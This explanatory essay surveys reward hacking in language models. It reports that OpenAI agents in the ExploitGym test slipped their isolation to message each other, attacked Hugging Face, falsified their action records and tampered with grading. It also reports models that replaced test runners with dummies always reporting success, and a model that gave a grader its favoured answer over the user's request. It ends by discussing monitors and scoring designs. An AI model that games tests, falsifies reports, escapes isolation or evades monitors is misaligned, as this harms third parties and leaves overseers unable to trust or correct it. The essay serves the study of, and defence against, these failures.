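In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what they were trying to achieve. OpenAI had given them a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and many agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

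OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They had already worked out how to produce the correct proof for any task, but they believed the scorer would also read the record of each agent's actions to check that the agent had used the intended flaw. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up that check, so the proof alone would have been enough.

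The agents worked on replacing the target program, falsifying their own records and interfering with the grading. If the score served as a reward, falsifying the records would be input tampering and interfering with the grading would be reward-function tampering. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly meant to reveal how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. METR also found falsified entries in about 7% of the records it evaluated, all on a small scale.

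The agents devised new methods and organised their work around what they thought the scorer would check, so a simple habit doesn't explain their behaviour well. Simple reward-seeking doesn't explain it well either, because some agents ran experiments that put their own scores at risk to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to do this unless it thought it had already failed. Some of the agents did think so, because they believed the scorer would disqualify them for having seen the answer.

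These conclusions are preliminary. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the records. Their remit did not cover earlier incidents during training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

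### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct test is to change a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did this by training two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, graders reward a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers ordinary loops. The other set reverses these preferences. The measure is

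grader gap = (share of compact loops in the first copy) − (share in the second).

If the first copy uses compact loops 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. Neither style is a way of cheating, so a large gap can't come from memorised exploits.

They applied the test to several stages of an o3 training run that targeted only capability, with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. The gaps stayed comparatively small when the documents set two other authorities against each other. In two further tests, the model's honesty depended much more at the late stage than earlier on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

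This is the best evidence here that training can make a model respond to reward itself, at least as the model understands it. It doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake. The model might please the grader to avoid modification or to gain influence later, and Højmark and colleagues don't separate these motives. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* similarly says of o3's reasoning about reward at the end of such training that "we can't tell what it is".

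One of their examples comes close to the choice in Turner's definition. A user asked a late-stage model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. Calling the model a reward optimiser in his sense would require evidence that it reliably makes such choices across many tasks. Giving a grader the answer it rewards is also less drastic than taking control of the grader.

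### Reward hacking without wider misalignment

Training can also produce frequent tampering without much general interest in reward. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two language models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks with many different loopholes. The models learned to overwrite tests and copy expected answers. In a group of tasks designed to have no universal exploit, the models found one by replacing the programs that ran the tests with dummies that always reported success. GPT-OSS often wrote something like "let's cheat" before doing this.

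The models also cheated more often in some new settings, but they tended to stop after trying the first exploit they thought of. In a maze task, they rarely looked for the file containing the reward function, which they could have found and exploited. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that training had given the models a set of exploits and a slight preference for using them, rather than a general drive for reward.

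Yudelson and Ivanov also found essentially no wider misalignment. On tests of sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and similar behaviour, both models scored about the same as before training. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had reported strong wider misalignment in 2025, but they had first trained their model on documents about reward hacking. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that such documents may lead a model to associate cheating with a malicious character. They acknowledge that their own training may have been too weak or too narrow.

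The two sets of results are compatible. Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of GPT-OSS and Kimi that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. The grader gap was 86 points for this version of GPT-OSS, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Kimi's gap rose much less. A model may therefore learn both particular tricks and a tendency to do what it thinks a grader wants, and the mix may vary with the model and its training. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often, so capability may not predict the result.

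### What the designs would need

Developers can start by keeping scoring code where a model can't edit it. A model could still falsify what the code reads, or get around its isolation, as the ExploitGym agents did through a shared service for installing software. The designs in earlier sections are meant to remove the incentive to tamper, but most require something current training doesn't provide.

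Current-reward-function optimisation is hard to apply to a language model trained with policy gradients. If the model plans, it plans inside its network, where designers can't specify the objective. Modification-considering value learning supplies a separate reward model, but to use it on a programming agent, developers would have to predict what the agent's code would do on a real computer system. They would also have to train two copies of the model for every surprising reward, which would take a lot of compute for a large model.

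Belief-based rewards require developers to read what a model believes about the world. Probes only partly succeeded at this in the measurement tampering benchmarks. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is easier to read. In a trial with OpenAI, METR used a classifier to search o3's reasoning on 2,752 past requests for signs of reward hacking, and a manual review confirmed the cases it flagged. But a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find faults in the scoring code and then repairing them.

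Approval-based designs need a supervisor who can rate many actions. One agent in REALab asked so many questions that a person answering one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 800 years to answer them all. An AI supervisor would be much cheaper, but its ratings would become another observed reward that the model could learn to inflate. A supervisor would also find it difficult to understand work like the ExploitGym agents' as well as MONA requires, because those agents' records were so long that METR had to delegate much of the reading to other AI agents.
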